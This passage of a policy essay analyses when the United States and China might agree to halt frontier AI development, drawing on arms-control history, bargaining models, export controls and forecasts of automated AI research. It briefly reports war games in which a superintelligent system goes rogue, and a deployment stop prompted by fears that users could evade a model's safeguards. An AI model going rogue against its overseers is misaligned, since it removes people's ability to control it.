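where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain and k is how much it minds falling behind. Suppose a halt is worth 4 to the United States and 6 to China. With k at 1, Washington values the deal at 2 and signs. With k at 3, it values the deal at −2 and refuses, although it would have gained.

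Critics answered that k, the weight a state gives to its rival's gains, is not fixed. Duncan Snidal showed in 1991 that concern about relative gains weakens when many states are involved, but this helps little in a contest between two. Robert Powell argued the same year that a state should worry about its rival's gain only if the rival could later use that gain against it by force. If war would do a state more harm than good, k should be close to zero. So the theory, like the case for racing, depends on whether an AI lead could be turned into domination.

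Coe and Vaynman also object that a government that wants superiority should still prefer to get it cheaply, through an agreement that preserves it, so wanting superiority cannot by itself explain why agreements are rare. The Joint Chiefs of 1963 partly fit this argument. They wanted superiority but rejected a treaty that its supporters said would preserve it, because they did not believe it would.

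### What inspectors can see

Coe and Vaynman's own explanation, which Gan also cites, is that inspections good enough to catch cheating can expose too much else. Their model has one state that is tempted to arm and another that watches it. Ignoring the discount for future gains, an agreement without inspections can hold if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × D − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects a failed effort. S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, D is what the new weapon would be worth to the cheater, and *k* is the cost of trying. This *k* is different from Grieco's k.

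Suppose S is 8, D is 50 and *k* is 2. If a secret effort has a 10 percent chance of success, the watching state must detect about 31 percent of failed attempts. If the chance rises to 15 percent, it must detect about 63 percent. So if a rival can cheat even slightly faster, monitoring must be much better. Battleships suited arms control because they were slow to build and hard to hide.

If spies and satellites cannot provide the required level of monitoring, inspectors have to make up the difference, and the arming state has to judge whether it can safely let them in. Coe and Vaynman show that stronger states, as well as weaker ones, have feared what inspectors would learn. Between the wars, Britain refused inspections that would have exposed how small its military stores were, and American officials worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.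 Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s even after suspending its weapons programmes, because the sites they wanted to see included the offices that protected Saddam Hussein.

By this standard, AI looks more like the aircraft of the 1920s than the battleships. Satellites can find a large data centre, but their images can't distinguish a forbidden training run from ordinary commercial work, and the companies that inspectors would visit hold the secrets that make up the American lead. Some of the data centres belong to private firms with no military role, which Coe and Vaynman think makes inspection less dangerous. A device that checked one fact and revealed nothing else, like the sensor at the missile factory, would help more than a general right of entry.

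### How far the cases can be trusted

Only a handful of cases exist, and historians remember them because something notable came of them. Nobody has a list of the limits that unequal rivals considered but never proposed. The cases also share participants, so the Soviet Union's experience in 1946 affected its answer in 1964. Stated reasons may be pretexts. Coe and Vaynman found that American officials sometimes proposed inspections they would not have accepted themselves, confident that Moscow would refuse.

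The record on verification is narrow too. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification rules since the Second World War, and only two major ones in other fields, on chemical weapons and on conventional forces in Europe. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, argues that hostile states will not limit weapons they consider critical, and that the United States tends to keep to an agreement long after its opponents have stopped. The 1987 missile treaty counts against the first claim, unless the Soviet missiles are judged, after the fact, not to have been critical.

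Negotiators could count launchers, ships and explosions and measure them in units that both sides accepted. Nobody has found such a unit for the ability of an AI system. A navy that scrapped its battleships needed years to replace them, far longer than a laboratory would need to copy a model.

Past a certain number, additional nuclear weapons add little. For decades China accepted having a few hundred warheads while its rivals had thousands, because a few that survived an attack would be enough to deter one. It is not known whether a model seven months behind the frontier would protect its owner in the same way.

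## When a bargain would be easiest to strike

Each nuclear power tried to stop testing just after finishing its own series of tests, so the date of a halt was part of the bargain. People who want the United States and China to halt AI development also disagree about the best date, because they make different guesses about what would persuade each government to negotiate.

### Five answers

One argument for bargaining early, while nobody knows who will win, is that a government with an even chance of losing has a reason to want limits on the winner, and that reason fades as it grows confident of winning. No one in the debate about a US–China halt clearly makes this argument. The closest text, *The Windfall Clause* (2020) by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, is about companies. It proposes that AI developers promise in advance to share any enormous profits, because the promise costs little while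 such profits seem unlikely. Aarne and Petrie's treaty model supports the argument, since a state with even odds of winning would sign even if it saw no danger in racing. But it is usually too early then to persuade a president that there is anything to stop.

Anthropic would wait until the American lead is wide. It wrote in May that the prospects for productive engagement with China on safety "are best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". It expects such a lead to attract allies, and the larger coalition to give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. A country far ahead can also hold out for good terms, since it would still be ahead after a few more months of bargaining. Anthropic was writing about safety talks rather than a halt, but Amodei's September essay also put global cooperation last in its sequence.

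It is harder to find anyone who recommends waiting for near parity, when neither side expects to win. The best support comes from the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a mutual pause requires less fear at parity than at any other gap. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to bring China almost level in July 2026, American policymakers began discussing restrictions on Chinese models, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The dialogue the two presidents had agreed to in May went ahead, but nobody in Washington proposed a limit on both countries. This is weak evidence against the claim that parity makes a pause easier, because the near-tie lasted only weeks.

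Others expect an agreement only after a frightening accident. Daniel Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his group had run about 100 war games, and that in many of them the players agreed on a worldwide AI shutdown, though usually too late, after a superintelligent system had gone rogue. He still found the results encouraging because they suggest that governments can change their minds quickly. By his account, the Trump administration went from opposing nearly all AI regulation to ordering a stop to the deployment of Anthropic's Claude, for fear that users could get around its safeguards. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, makes a similar prediction about military AI in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, saying that deadly mistakes would recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

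An accident could lead to a bargain only if it frightened both governments and still left them time to act. The July break-in at Hugging Face was not bad enough. Two months later the governments agreed to tell each other about serious incidents, but neither offered to slow down. American laboratories are more likely to have the first serious accident because they are ahead, and Beijing could see such an accident as American carelessness or as a chance to catch up.

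The AI Futures Project wants a bargain before AI systems can do AI research by themselves. Once research is automated, a lead of months could become decisive before diplomats have time to react, and the leading state would have less reason to negotiate. In *AI 2040*, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

Kokotajlo guesses that China's leaders believe time is on their side, and that they will want a deal once they realise that American compute will keep them behind and that they do not have decades to catch up. When 80,000 Hours asked which government was less likely to end up wanting a deal, he said probably the American one, because the country in the lead tends to think the situation is fine. On this account, the best time for a deal is after Beijing has lost confidence and before automated research has made Washington too confident.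 That period could be short, and it might never come if Washington becomes too confident first.

### Why the direction of the gap counts as much as its size

In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly and some settlement would leave both better off. One of his answers was that no authority can hold states to their promises. A rising state can promise to keep to today's terms, but both sides know it will be able to demand better ones later, so its rival may prefer to fight now. Robert Powell developed the point in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006), showing that bargaining breaks down when power shifts so far and so fast that nothing the rising state can offer today makes up for what the declining state expects to lose.

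An AI race can take the place of the war in this argument. Suppose that control of the most powerful AI is worth 100, and that each country loses 15 in money and danger by racing for it. If the United States has a 70 percent chance of winning, the race is worth 70 − 15 = 55 to it and 30 − 15 = 15 to China. Both countries would do better with a halt that gives the United States 70 percent of the eventual benefits and China 30 percent. The table shows the same deal two years later, if the odds have changed.

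| | Today | In two years, if the lag has shrunk | In two years, if the lag has grown |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chance of winning a race | 70 percent | 45 percent | 90 percent |
| Value of a race to the United States | 55 | 30 | 75 |
| Value of a race to China | 15 | 40 | −5 |
| Value of the original deal (US, China) | 70, 30 | 70, 30 | 70, 30 |
| American shares that both would accept | 55 to 85 | 30 to 60 | 75 to 100 |
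| Who leaves the deal | Nobody | China | United States |

In the middle column, China's chip factories have kept growing during the halt. In the right-hand column, American data centres have multiplied, and automated research would let the US use them to make faster AI progress if the race resumed. Neither country has cheated in either case.

An American official who foresees the middle column will discount the deal today. Suppose the first two years account for a tenth of its total value, after which the two sides renegotiate and settle halfway, at an American share of 45. The deal is then worth

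0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 45 = 47.5

to the United States, less than the 55 it expects from racing at once. Even if China gave up its entire share for the first two years, the total would be only 50.5. The United States would race, although both countries would gain if the original terms could last. It would have signed if it had expected its chances to fall by 16 points or fewer.

If China's lag is shrinking, Washington's position is weakening, and it might act now by sprinting for superintelligence or cutting off more chips. This works only if American laboratories can build superintelligence before China's position improves, so officials who expect it within a few years have more reason to try. Beijing could reassure them by accepting limits on its chip factories, which it would least like to give up.

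If automated research makes the American lead grow, China's odds will worsen over time. Racing would not preserve its current odds, because the lead would keep growing during the race. Its options for acting now are sabotage, pressure on Taiwan or an early agreement. An agreement would be by far the safest, provided that it also covered automated research.

Fearon's problem arises only from whatever keeps changing after the agreement is signed. Freezing models, research and chips together would remove most of it, but that halt would also be the hardest to win support for and to inspect. Plan A lets compute grow and relies instead on each side's ability to destroy the other's new data centres. Kokotajlo argues that this makes leaving the agreement more damaging every year, because the destruction would set each economy back further. He says the United States would give up its lead in algorithms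 but lock in some of its lead in compute.

He compares the arrangement to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose officials coordinated continuously without trusting each other. Constant contact would let the two governments adjust the terms in small steps before the odds had moved far, which would avoid Powell's problem. But one reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the plan assumed that the treaty would eventually collapse.

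Each government acts on its own forecast of the gap, and the two forecasts need not agree.

| | Beijing expects to catch up | Beijing expects to fall further behind |
|---|---|---|
| Washington expects its lead to shrink | Washington wants a freeze soon, Beijing would rather wait | Both have reason to sign soon |
| Washington expects its lead to grow | Both wait | Beijing wants a deal soon, Washington would rather wait |

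If Kokotajlo is right about Beijing, and Trump's confidence is genuine, both governments are waiting, and at least one must be wrong about where the gap is heading. Fearon's article also covers this case, in which rivals fail to settle because each has private information and a reason to exaggerate its strength. The Straits Times reported that Bessent outlined an exchange of testing methods in his New York speech. That exchange could help a little, because governments that measured models the same way would find it harder to disagree about the trend.

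Both forecasts could also come true, one after the other. The compute gap is widening now, and automated research would add to the American lead over the next few years, while Chinese chip factories could narrow it in the 2030s. Beijing would then do best to sign soon and keep its chip factories out of the deal, while Washington would do best to wait until its lead peaked, if it could recognise the peak.

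### Widening the gap first

Export controls are the main tool for deliberately changing the gap, and Anthropic would use them before any serious bargaining. If they produced the 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic hopes for, China would not match the American systems of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, giving democracies time to set the rules. Also, the more the controls hurt China, the more Beijing would value relief from them.

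A wider gap would give Washington more time to respond to cheating. In the example built on Gan's catch-up formula, the trailing state needs 12 months to catch up. If controls halved the speed of its own research, it would need about 16.5 months. Halving what it learns from the leader, as curbs on distillation might, would have the same effect, and doing both would lengthen the catch-up time to 24 months.

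The first objection is the mistrust already visible in September's Chinese commentary. Friedman notes that the concessions that would attract Beijing, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones most likely to make a deal unacceptable in Washington. Years of arguing that China must stay behind would make those concessions even harder to defend in Congress.

Kokotajlo thinks the controls have probably made cooperation less likely, though he gives little weight to hurt feelings, since rivals can bargain without liking each other. He worries more that smuggling would leave Beijing unable to prove compliance.

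Another objection follows from Fearon's argument. A country whose lead is about to grow cannot credibly promise restraint, so widening the gap first makes American promises less believable just as Washington starts to make them. Anthropic also describes the competition as a continuing contest with no finish line. If so, the United States will never reach a point where it has finished getting ahead and can turn to bargaining. The timing is also awkward, because Anthropic wants the wide lead in 2028, and it expects transformative AI to have arrived by then.

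### What the controls have bought since 2022

Washington began restricting advanced chips in October 2022. The controls have hurt Chinese labs, as their leaders acknowledge, but have not produced the wide American lead in models that Anthropic wants. Chinese companies turned to renting compute abroad. Business Standard, citing the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that rented foreign data centres could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The institute expects smuggled chips to supply another 7 percent by then, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, a Bloomberg report. American officials are now trying to close both channels, which together would supply about two-fifths of China's advanced compute.

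The White House has said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 under this arrangement, using Nvidia servers in Thailand, as the analyst Ryan Fedasiuk recalled in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, has claimed that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Ant Group also built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American companies may not export to China. His evidence appeared in a social media post, so it deserves less weight than the White House statement.

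The rule of 16 November is the first serious attempt to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. An exporter now needs a licence to send such chips to any data centre, anywhere, that will offer Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100s. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of the training run for Kimi K2 Thinking and the H100 speed given by Scher and colleagues, that many chips could repeat the run in about two months. They are far too few to train a model at today's frontier. Fedasiuk calls the rule a long-overdue step whose effect depends on enforcement. The rule also repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department says it never enforced.

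The evidence on Chinese self-sufficiency in chips is mixed. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they may legally buy, because they were trying to build their own chip industry, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A country that turns down chips is harder to bribe with them. But Bessent also thought the Chinese industry was "probably many years behind", so demand for foreign chips may return if domestic ones disappoint. China's effort to build its own industry also began before the export controls, so the controls did not cause all of it.

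Export controls have not stopped Beijing from negotiating. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the November rule broke the two leaders' understandings, but Xi received Trump warmly in Shenzhen three days after the rule came out. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that China needs "to stop this spiral of additional export controls". On 24 November Beijing extended the suspension of its ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and armed forces need. It had imposed the ban in December 2024 to retaliate for an earlier round of chip controls. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing was keeping the AI dispute separate from the trade truce and retained "a re-escalation switch".

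The US and China now bargain over chips, but their deals have concerned minerals, tariffs and aircraft. Trump allowed H200 sales to China in return for a share of the revenue. Neither government has announced a Chinese concession on AI development in exchange for chips, and Washington does not seem to have asked for one.

Trump's commitment to the export controls is also in doubt. In November he lobbied Nvidia to bring back Jensen Huang, who had argued for selling more chips to China and had just resigned as chief executive. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, told Bloomberg that Beijing would see Huang's return as a sign that Trump "believes in tech exports to China". Beijing has little reason to offer restraint in exchange for chips it expects to get anyway.

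### The claims against the calendar

Kokotajlo's median forecast in July was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. His group has since moved its forecast of an intelligence explosion to 2027. Under Plan A, as Gan summarises it, the two countries agree in 2029, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. On the July forecast, a 2029 deal would come slightly after the date supporters of an early bargain most want to beat. On the newer forecast, it would come about two years too late and be more like the late shutdowns in the war games.

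Trump leaves office in January 2029, so his successor would almost certainly negotiate any deal made that year. Xi would probably still be in charge of China, since he is widely expected to win a fourth term at next year's party congress. The congress also gives him a reason to keep relations calm in the meantime.

The current talks follow a much faster calendar. Trump and Xi expect to meet at the G20 summit in December, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. An American inquiry into Chinese manufacturing overcapacity, which could lead to new tariffs, should finish around the end of the year. The same officials handle trade and AI, so a quarrel over tariffs could easily interrupt the AI dialogue. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that farm trade was much easier to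 advance than AI or chip controls, and that starting with something easy could build trust. That is sensible advice for the truce, but if the 2027 forecast is right, following it would use up much of the time available for a halt.

The United States could delay automated research without waiting for China. Kokotajlo suggests requiring AI companies to use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers and 20 percent for research and training, which now take perhaps half. He guesses that this would slow American progress by 25 to 50 percent, and he expects Chinese progress to slow with it. He offered these figures off the top of his head, but the rule would give negotiators more time, and compliance would be fairly easy to check.

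### Which claims could be checked

| Claim | What an observer could check | When |
|---|---|---|
| A wide lead makes Washington readier to bargain | Whether officials who name a sufficient lead in advance make an offer once CAISI measures it | 2027 and 2028 |
| Near parity makes both sides readier | Whether either government proposes mutual limits in the weeks after a strong Chinese release | Each major release |
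| An accident produces agreement | What the two governments offer each other after each reported incident | Already possible |
| Automated research closes the opportunity | Whether the lag grows as AI does more of the research, and whether American terms harden as it does | 2027 and 2028 |
| Chip controls can buy restraint | Whether Beijing offers inspection or a limit on AI in return for relief | From the January truce deadline |

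The claim for bargaining early is the hardest to test, because nobody can return to a time when the outcome was more open. Testing the claim about a wide lead requires someone to first specify how large a lead counts as wide. War games allow a cleaner experiment than real incidents do. Organisers could randomly vary the size of the gap, its direction and the severity of the accident across games, then record when the players reached a deal and whether it came in time. The players would not be presidents, but a hundred such games would teach us more about the gap's effect than a hundred that all started from the same lead.
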